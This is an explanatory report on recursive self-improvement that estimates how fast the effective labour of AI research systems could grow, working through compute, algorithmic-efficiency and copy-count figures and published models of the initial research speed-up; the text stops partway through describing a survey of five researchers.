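# Recursive self-improvement and the growth of AI labour: how fast a population of AI researchers could expand

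## What AI labour is and how its growth is measured

AI labour is the research work that AI systems do. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better ways of training the next model. The amount of this labour a company has depends on how many copies of a model it can run and how fast each copy works. Both can grow far faster than a human workforce, because a company can add a thousand copies of a model mainly by getting more chips, without having to find and hire a thousand researchers.

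Better AI can speed up AI research, and faster research produces better AI. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Nobody knows how fast AI labour would grow if AI systems did all the research, and published estimates vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, roughly estimates that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, now grows about tenfold a year. Some models of fully automated research give growth of a thousandfold a year or more.

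### Models, copies and compute

A model is a very large file of numbers that turns an input, such as a request for code, into an output. Training sets those numbers and takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. After training, a company can load the same file onto many chips and run many instances of the model at once, called copies, each working on its own task. All copies start out equally able, and adding more requires no further training.

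The number of AI agents (copies of a model that each work through a task of many steps on their own) that a given stock of chips can run depends on how much hardware each copy needs. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* that the memory on those chips could support 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all ran on frontier models, the most capable of the day. The same hardware could support billions of agents running on efficient open models. A count of "AI researchers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model they run on.

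Running copies is only one use of compute. Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute (K) is used to run it. Experiment compute (E) is used to test research ideas, mostly through training runs that never become a product. Experiments use more compute than outsiders tend to expect. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that final training runs took only a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this share was about 10% for OpenAI in 2024. A chip that is running an experiment cannot run an AI researcher at the same time, so a larger research workforce may leave less compute for its experiments.

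### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms as well as from chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, so if efficiency triples, the same capability takes a third of the compute. For example, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

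Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute and triples its algorithmic efficiency, its effective compute grows sixfold. It can then train a model that would have taken six times its original compute with the old methods.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two complications with this multiplication. First, much of the gain probably comes from better training data, so "algorithmic" may be the wrong word. Second, a single multiplier makes sense only if an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones, and some innovations don't. In one experiment, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. Where gains depend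 on scale, a company that stopped adding training compute would get less out of new algorithms than past figures suggest.

### From effective compute to effective labour

Suppose a company runs 2,000 copies of a model, and each works ten times as fast as a human researcher. Its AI labour is 2,000 × 10, or the work of 20,000 researchers. Now suppose a better model arrives that costs the same to run and works at the same speed, but an hour of its work is worth two hours of the old model's. Effective AI labour (L) includes this difference in quality:

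L = copies × speed × quality adjustment = 2,000 × 10 × 2 = 40,000.

The three factors are interchangeable in the formula but less so in practice. Fifty copies at human speed and one copy at fifty times human speed supply the same labour, but only the fast copy can speed up a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. The quality adjustment is the least reliable of the three, because it assumes that enough ordinary copies can replace one very good one. That seems reasonable for routine programming, but it may be false for an idea that no ordinary researcher would have had.

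Ten times the effective compute could mean ten times the labour if the company kept a model of the same ability and running it took a tenth of the compute. But effective compute measures training, and the compute needed to run a model may not fall at the same rate. The company may also prefer to use the gain to train a larger, more capable model. Suppose the new model takes five times as much compute to run. The chips that ran 2,000 copies of the original model can now run 400, which at the same speed supply the raw labour of 4,000 researchers, down from 20,000. If an hour of the new model's work is worth eight of the original's, effective labour, L, is 32,000, which is 60% more than before the tenfold increase in effective compute.

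The numbers in that example are invented, but the trade-off is real. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an openly speculative essay from an AI safety group, guesses how an AI company might divide the gain once its systems match the best human researchers. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would bring three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast, which makes 3.75 times the raw labour. The rest of the gain would go into making the copies more able. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that advanced models will need much more compute to run and that a large part of useful work will need those models. Companies might also use much of the new compute for research or for generating training data.

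Cunningham and colleagues write effective labour more compactly, as K × Q^γ. K is the amount of inference compute rather than a head count, Q is the model's capability (they write C), and the exponent γ sets how much a gain in capability counts relative to a gain in compute. If more capable models need more compute to run, γ has to be lower to account for it.

### Multiples, doublings and orders of magnitude

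Researchers report growth in several units, which can be converted into one another. A growth multiple is the factor by which something increases in a year. If the multiple is g, the number of doublings in the year is log g ÷ log 2, and the doubling time is twelve months divided by that number. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings a year, or one every 3.6 months. Thousandfold growth is about ten doublings a year, or one about every five weeks.

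Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. These rates correspond to doubling times of about five and a half months for agent capacity and just under nine months for computing capacity.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. Orders of magnitude add as growth compounds, so one year of thousandfold growth equals three years of tenfold annual growth.

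### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same, even if growth is very fast, as when a population grows tenfold every year. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. In hyperbolic growth, the best-known case, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by computer designers, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months. Chalmers (2010) quotes the argument in *The Singularity* and traces it to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. The table compares these shrinking intervals with a constant doubling time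 of two years.

| Doublings | Size | Months elapsed, constant interval | Months elapsed, interval halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4× | 48 | 36 |
| 3 | 8× | 72 | 42 |
| 4 | 16× | 96 | 45 |
| 5 | 32× | 120 | 46.5 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 240 | 47.95 |

The last column never reaches 48 months. Yudkowsky later withdrew his endorsement of the argument, which relied on hardware trends, but the arithmetic is still the clearest illustration of hyperbolic growth.

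Both patterns come out of one equation. Let X be the thing that grows, and let its rate of increase be

dX/dt = k·X^p.

Growth is exponential when p = 1, because the rate is then proportional to size. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before by a factor of 2^(p−1), and X goes to infinity at a finite date. The table's last column shows p = 2. With p = 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and X goes to infinity after about fifteen times the length of the first doubling. That curve would be hard to tell from an exponential for a good while.

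*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that equations in which X becomes infinite at a critical date are useful over a limited period, and that something left out of the equations takes over before that date. The essay also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without a critical date. If dX/dt = X·log X, the growth rate keeps rising, but X is finite at every future time. And if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, perhaps because a new model has to be trained, X cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain per round.

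### Good's argument and its missing step

The idea that AI research might take off in this way dates back to at least the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a better one again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make.

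The first steps of Good's argument are hard to fault if one grants that the machine exists. But his conclusion does not "unquestionably" follow, because a machine that can improve on itself may improve by less each time. The argument relies on what Chalmers calls a "proportionality thesis", the unstated assumption that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain in intelligence instead leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine is still better than the one that built it, as Good said, but intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point.

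Researchers find the easy improvements first, and the remaining ones are harder. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady. More capable AI researchers help offset this difficulty, so the outcome depends on whether their ability grows faster than the problems get harder. Good's argument and the observation that ideas get harder to find are not enough to settle this, so it has to be measured.

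Good also wrote about intelligence, whereas much of the recent modelling is about labour. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which the machines only get faster, and mentions Solomonoff's version, in which the population of AI researchers grows rapidly. Intelligence, speed and population correspond roughly to the three factors of effective labour. The number of AI researchers at a company could explode without any of them becoming cleverer, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accordingly describes one common type of model as a "labour explosion".

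### What counts as recursive self-improvement

People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often mean different things by the term. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorted its uses in a short note about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. All of them involve some feedback from the abilities of models to the improvement of models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

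Even a single author may use the term in different ways. Cunningham (2026) notes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Clark has also written of a "maximalist" version, the autonomous one, and a more "prosaic" version in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the gains compound. Lermen objects in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky used the term in 2008 in an older, narrower sense, to mean a single running AI that rewrites its own algorithm, which is quite different from a company's models helping to train the next model.

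Cunningham and colleagues clear up the confusion by naming four ideas separately. A *feedback loop* exists when a system's current outputs become its future inputs, which is true of most technologies. *R&D automatability* means that AI can by itself make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost, though companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems can keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. An *intelligence explosion*, in their strict usage, requires capabilities to go to infinity in finite time, which is a much stronger condition than any Good needed.

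None of the first three guarantees the next. Even with AI systems doing every research job, progress could slow down if problems got harder faster than the systems got better. Progress could also speed up for a time while people still did essential parts of the work.

This report uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly to mean that AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce still better ones, however much of the work humans still do. In this sense it is already under way, but that is almost no evidence of how fast it is. The report uses "full automation of AI research" for arguments that depend on AI doing all the research, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for those that depend on progress speeding up without outside help.

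## Where the figure of tenfold growth a year comes from

The figure of tenfold growth a year comes from extrapolating three trends: cheaper hardware, rising spending on it and better algorithms. It assumes that all three continue at their past pace, with no speed-up from AI systems taking over the research. Estimates of recursive self-improvement start from a baseline like this and add that speed-up.

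### The Google DeepMind calculation

Genewein and colleagues begin with hardware. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Together these make 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold annual growth in the compute behind the largest training runs. Algorithmic efficiency adds a factor of about 3, so the annual growth in effective compute is

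1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10.

They place this figure at the lower end of published estimates and warn that the uncertainty compounds along with the growth. Ten years at this rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Where one copy of a model can run today, ten billion copies could then run, which is more than the number of people alive.

Of the three factors, growth in investment is the most likely to stop first. The other two multiply to 4.5, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. If spending stayed flat, the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work would therefore fall to about a quarter each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A company with a constant budget could still quadruple its AI workforce every year, as long as the workers were no more capable than today's.

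### The case for twenty-five-fold growth

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates a slightly different quantity, the growth of AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. In its baseline, the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year and the inference compute available grows 2.5-fold, so the AI population can grow 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year.

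MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons for the factor of ten. The first is that prices have fallen. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a model that scored better on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04 for the same number, or 500 times less. The second reason is theoretical. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective training compute grows more than tenfold. They assume that each doubling of effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability. The factor of 2.5 is based mainly on the computing power of deployed Nvidia chips, which has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and is adjusted upward to account for other chips.

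Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster, because 25-fold annual growth is an increase of 2,400%, and 2,400% divided by 4% is 600. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio. AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months at 25-fold annual growth, while human effort doubles every 17.7 years at 4%, which is about 82 times as long. The gap is very large by either measure, but the choice of measure matters for their claims about slowdowns.

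### Why 25 and 10 differ

The DeepMind calculation counts chips once, while MacAskill and Moorhouse count them twice, first because more training compute produces models that need less compute to run, and again because more inference compute runs more of those models. Without rounding, their growth factors multiply to 4.5 × 3 × 2.5 = 33.75, three times the DeepMind figure of 11.25. Counting chips twice isn't a mistake in itself, because a bigger training run benefits every copy of the resulting model and a company with more chips can also run more copies. Effective compute is a resource, and research effort is what a workforce can do with it.

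The exchange rate between training compute and running compute is more doubtful. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in a footnote that developers who want the best model for a given amount of training compute increase its size and its training data in equal proportion. Halving both cuts training compute to a quarter, because training compute depends on their product, but only halves the compute needed to run the model. By this rule, a tenfold gain in effective training compute reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only about 3.2. Research effort would then grow about eightfold a year (3.2 × 2.5). The same footnote cites an experiment with a simple board game in which a tenfold increase in training compute replaced a fifteenfold increase in running compute. That would support the factor of ten, but it's unclear how well the result applies to language models.

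The price comparison has a different flaw, which is that it counts the gain from cheaper chips twice. Cheaper chips lower the price of tokens, and they are also one reason the stock of inference compute grows 2.5-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes, using a large dataset of what it cost to run standard tests on past and current models. For frontier models, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They then restricted the data to open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year. Multiplying that by 2.5 gives growth of about 7.5-fold a year.

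Both corrections therefore bring 25 down to about 8, slightly below the DeepMind figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect 25-fold growth to last. In their scenario for the next decade without a feedback loop, research effort grows about 12-fold a year on average. But they also argue that 25 may understate the current rate. It leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, which add another factor of three by Anthropic's informal estimate. It also assumes that companies use the whole gain to run more copies, when more capable copies might be worth more than additional ones.

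### Checking the growth in chips

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts growth in the computing capacity of all AI chips at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a little under DeepMind's 3.75. The hardware factor may explain the difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in new AI chips grows only 1.35-fold a year, and multiplying that by 2.5 gives about 3.4.

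The average of 3.3 includes the rush that followed the release of ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at that rate too, because recent chips come to make up most of it. The total grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, which is already close to that rate. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

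Leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025. A company can only sustain such a lead in growth by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If a company started with a tenth of the world's computing power and grew fourfold a year while the global stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have all of it in about five years.

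The investment trend also looks less secure when compared with total budgets. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which is growth of 1.5- to 1.6-fold a year. Spending on AI hardware can grow faster than this only while AI's share of the budget is rising. At 2.5-fold growth a year, annual spending of $10 billion would reach $95 trillion after ten years, not far short of the output of the world economy.

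Physical limits could constrain growth even if there were enough money. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their power requirements and hardware costs doubled every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth of training compute for notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI puts it at about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. At these rates, training runs would reach those limits in six or seven years.

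### Checking the gains from algorithms

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, lists three estimates of algorithmic progress: Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a figure of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the threefold figure of Gundlach and colleagues. All three imply halving times of six to eight months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's figure is for the compute used to train a model, the figure from Gundlach and colleagues is for the cost of running one, and Amodei's is a guess.

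Researchers usually estimate the training figure in one of two ways. They can pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell from model to model. This often leaves them with only a handful of data points, and it has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold progress in a year. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and date. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on the subject, admits that a model in one of his own papers assumed every company had equally good software at any given time. Correcting for this might cut the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

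Comparing individual models avoids some of these assumptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, a much older model, but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge. From the relationship between compute and scores on that test, Epoch AI estimates an improvement of two- to fivefold a year. Ho's own best guess for all training, including the later stages that most studies miss, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He says the guess might change from one day to the next.

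Cunningham and colleagues list some lower estimates. For the main training run, one estimate is threefold a year. Another is 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, since some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale. For the whole training process, they list 3.5-fold as well as Ho's tenfold. Ho's figure already includes the later improvements for which MacAskill and Moorhouse add an extra factor of three, so using both would count those improvements twice.

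At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and finds that the compute needed halves every two months. This is the rate of catching up with existing models, which a developer can do by training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train. Nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet, so progress at the frontier could be much slower. The 60-fold figure is more relevant to a company that wants many low-compute copies of a model it has already built, although it measures the compute needed to train them rather than to run them.

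Threefold annual algorithmic progress has come from a growing research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff numbers at frontier companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the compute for experiments has been growing as well. If hiring levelled off and AI systems didn't make up the difference, progress would probably slow, especially if the easy improvements were found first. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a similar slowdown in their scenario of a decade without a feedback loop. Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, and algorithmic progress falls from threefold to twofold a year to keep its past proportion to compute. The most recent data may also include a little of the feedback that a baseline should leave out, because AI systems already help with the research.

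### What falling prices do and don't show

Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster than almost any estimate of algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues cite an average fall of 13-fold a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. Epoch AI gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Because these are the prices customers pay, they also reflect cheaper chips, more efficient serving of many users at once, and competition. Competition can make prices fall faster than costs only until profit margins can shrink no further.

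A fixed level of performance is also the wrong measure for a company that wants the best available model to do its research. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that people use grows about tenfold. The comparison is rough, because they don't know the size of the models that produce those tokens. If it holds, access to frontier models will get more expensive even as last year's abilities become cheap. An AI company with its own chips doesn't pay the market price for its AI researchers, but it can't use the chips they occupy to serve customers.

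### The range of growth rates

The table multiplies growth in chips by growth in algorithmic efficiency. The low case combines the recent growth in new chips with the bottom of Ho's range. The central case uses the growth of the chip stock since 2022 and a threefold gain from algorithms. The high case assumes that a leading company's compute grows as fast as OpenAI's did and that algorithms improve at the rate of Ho's best guess.

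| Case | Chips, per year | Algorithms, per year | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 125× | 3,125× |
| Central | 3.3× | 3× | 9.9× | 970× | 95,000× |
| High | 4× | 10× | 40× | 64,000× | 102 million× |

If effective labour grows in step with effective compute, a company that starts with AI labour worth 1,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 125,000 after three years in the low case, 970,000 in the central case and 64 million in the high case. The central case assumes that chips grow 3.3-fold a year, but total growth would still be about tenfold a year if chips grew 2.6-fold, as in the latest year, and algorithms improved fourfold, as Amodei guessed. The high case is plausible for a year or two, but five years of it would require a single company to have a thousand times its present compute.

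### How much slowing the argument can stand

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that even if AI progress became a hundred times slower, the combined research effort of humans and AI would still grow far faster than before. They assume that AI systems already contribute as much research as people do, so growth in AI effort strongly affects the total.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "a hundred times slower" means. If it means a hundredth of the annual percentage increase, the claim is true. Growth of 25-fold is an increase of 2,400% a year, and a hundredth of that is 24%, six times the 4% a year at which human research effort grows. But the more natural reading is that whatever now takes a year would take a century. Growing 25-fold over a century means growing 3.3% a year, which is slower than human research effort. With tenfold growth, the figure is 2.3%.

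The first reading also gives different answers for different units of time. Growth of 25-fold a year is about 31% a month. A hundredth of that is 0.31% a month, or 3.8% a year, which eliminates the sixfold advantage over human research. So the claim fails for a hundredfold slowdown. It holds for a tenfold slowdown, under which AI research effort would grow by 38% a year from the 25-fold baseline, or 26% from the tenfold baseline, and would double every two or three years.

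MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of technological progress in ten years would take roughly one doubling of total research effort every year. The 25-fold trend amounts to about 4.6 doublings a year and the tenfold trend to about 3.3, so each could slow by that factor before falling below the required rate. They allow that slow experiments and scarce equipment could raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase over the decade, in which case the tenfold trend could slow only by a factor of 2.5. Their conservative scenario still meets this higher requirement. Training runs stop growing, but inference compute doubles each year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold, so research effort grows fivefold. This assumes, however, that each gain in effective compute brings a matching gain in useful research. A later web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a warning that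 scaling may plausibly start to yield much smaller improvements, and that returns to the main stage of training seem to be diminishing faster than before.

A slowdown would also delay the point at which AI contributes as much research as people do, which is the starting point for the whole argument. If AI now supplied 1% of the world's research effort and grew tenfold a year, it would match human researchers in about two years. If the trend ran ten times slower, it would take about 24 years, and for most of that time total research effort would grow only a little faster than it does today.

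## How many AI researchers could run at the start, and how much faster research would go

The size of the first AI workforce depends largely on how many chips the company that built it already has. When AI systems can first do all the work of human AI researchers, the company will have a large stock of chips that it used for training, and it can switch those chips to running copies of the systems.

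### From training chips to copies

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson (2025) reason in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a company with enough chips to train such a model could then use those chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

Two standard rules of thumb give the same figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token of training data. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. Suppose a company takes 100 days to train a model with 750 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. These inputs are illustrative, but the duration is realistic, since *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*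 (Lee, 2025) puts GPT-4's training at 90 to 100 days.

1. Training takes 6 × 750 billion × 15 trillion = 6.75 × 10²⁵ operations.
2. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the chips perform about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
3. A copy that writes ten tokens a second needs 2 × 750 billion × 10 = 1.5 × 10¹³ operations a second.
4. Dividing the second result by the third gives about 520,000 copies.

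The number of parameters cancels out, which leaves

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy).

A bigger model therefore usually means a larger workforce, because the company needs more chips to train it. Developers usually increase model size and data in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in training compute means a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data. If training time stays the same, the chips used for training could then run 5.2 million copies. At recent rates, training compute grows a hundredfold in about three years, which fits Eth and Davidson's expectation of many millions of copies within a few years.

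The calculation optimistically assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, although writing text one token at a time puts heavy demands on memory. But it counts only the chips from a single training run, and a company may have many more. According to Lee, Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete around 70 training runs of GPT-4's size in the time the original took. By the same reasoning, it could run around 70 times as many copies of GPT-4 as the original training chips could.

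Another approach starts from a company's whole stock of chips. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes that the leading company has the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027 and uses 5% of them to run AI researchers. It estimates that this is enough to run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second each, and treats them as equivalent to 50,000 agents working 30 times as fast as the best humans. Together the copies would produce 80 million tokens a second, the same as 8 million copies running at ten tokens a second.

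### How much work a copy does

None of this shows how many human researchers the copies could replace, because having enough chips to run them doesn't mean the model can do a researcher's whole job. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI already had the inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

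The first models that can do the whole job may also need a lot of compute per task. Models often do better when they reason at length before answering, and Eth and Davidson consider that an AI system might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do only as much research as a few thousand human experts.

This handicap would probably not last long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall in the cost of a given level of AI performance at about 13-fold a year. If that rate continues, a thousandfold handicap would disappear in about two years and eight months, or sooner if the AI researchers themselves sped up the improvements.

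Eth and Davidson also point out that AI systems are unlikely to reach human level at every task at once. By the time they can do the hardest parts of AI research, they will probably be far better than people at many of the other parts. People would by then have moved to the tasks that AI does worst. If AI systems did 95% of the tasks, for example, human researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. Much of the increase in research labour could therefore come before full automation.

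### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

"Full automation" could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones, so a model of what happens next has to specify a starting point. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that 30 AI copies replace each human researcher, and that each copy is as capable as the researcher and thinks 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, so a company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 copies doing the work of 900,000 people.

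Davidson and Houlden chose these numbers as a middle option among definitions ranging from a tenfold to a 100,000-fold increase in labour, rather than deriving them from a count of chips. With a weak definition, their model would start when progress was still slow, and because it holds compute constant, it would miss the boost from new chips during that period. Much of the acceleration they want to study would already have happened if they used a strong definition. They also allow that real AI systems will have different strengths from people, so "30 copies at 30 times the speed" means any AI workforce that would have the same effect on progress.

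The stipulation is roughly in line with the count above. If we take ten tokens a second as human speed, a copy working 30 times as fast writes 300 tokens a second. The chips that could run 520,000 copies at ten tokens a second could run about 17,000 at 300, assuming faster copies are no less efficient. That is a little over half of what a company with 1,000 researchers would need, but the company would probably have other chips.

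### Why 900 times the labour is not 900 times the progress

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and on the day they start work there is no more of it than the day before. With 900 times the labour, each hour of thought has a 900th of the experiment compute it used to have. People working in parallel also duplicate one another's efforts and spend time coordinating. Davidson and Houlden represent both problems in a simple function, a standard form that economists use for production:

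pace of software progress ∝ (labour)^α × (experiment compute)^(1−α).

The exponent α sets how much labour matters relative to experiments. The assumed value is α = 0.5, so doubling labour alone makes progress 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as fast, while doubling both labour and experiment compute makes it twice as fast. The full equation also has a term for improvements getting harder to find as software gets better, but that term hardly changes on the first day.

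The parallel penalty λ applies to headcount. If a company has n times as many researchers, their combined labour counts as n^λ times as much. With λ = 0.6, 30 times as many researchers count as 30^0.6 = 7.7 times the labour. Speed carries no such penalty in this calculation. The stipulated workforce therefore has two effects:

- Thirty times as many researchers make progress 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8 times as fast.
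- Thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times as fast.

Together they make software progress about 15 times as fast. Without the penalty for working in parallel, it would be 30 times as fast, the square root of 900, so most of the shortfall from 900 comes from the fixed supply of experiment compute.

Speed matters more than numbers because only faster researchers can shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. In the model, a company would progress 7.7 times as fast if it replaced each researcher with 900 AI copies working at human speed, and 30 times as fast if it replaced each with one copy thinking 900 times as fast.

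The equation that drives Davidson and Houlden's simulation applies the penalty to all research input, without treating speed separately. With the same values of α and λ, 900 times the labour gives a speed-up of 900^0.3, or 7.7, about half their headline figure of 15.

Both exponents are uncertain, but α affects the speed-up more. If α were 0.3, the combined speed-up would be about 5, and if it were 0.7, about 45. Changing λ by the same amount, to 0.4 or 0.8, gives a range of only 11 to 21. The function also assumes that extra thinking can always make up for some of the missing compute, but there may be hard limits to that, as there may be to parallel work.

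### Other estimates of the initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden compare the result with several estimates that don't rely on the function. Two come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with researchers from leading AI companies. Others come from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who forecast the effect of two imagined systems. Their "superhuman coder" matches a company's best programmer, and their "superhuman AI researcher" matches its best researcher at everything. Both are 30 times as fast as the people they replace and 30 times as numerous. Davidson and Houlden think the workforce they assume is closer to the superhuman coder. The last row of the table is a guess by Eth and Davidson that the doubling time of AI efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two.

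| Method | Evidence | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Research function | Assumed values, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 | 15× |
| Asking about the overall pace | Five current or former AI company researchers | 10× |
| Asking about each source of gain separately | The same five researchers | 28× |
| Asking about work with a tenth of the compute | Six AI safety researchers, with adjustments by Kokotajlo and Lifland | 21× |
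| Item-by-item estimate, superhuman coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgement | 5× |
| Item-by-item estimate, superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgement | 417× |
| Rough guess | Eth and Davidson's judgement | 3× to 6× |

### The survey of five researchers

In March 2024, the interviewers described a company where 30 copies of each employee worked 30 times as fast, and asked how long the company would take to make the progress that would otherwise take three, ten or thirty years. In this scenario, compute for training and experiments would keep growing at its recent pace, and the copies would have additional compute of their own.

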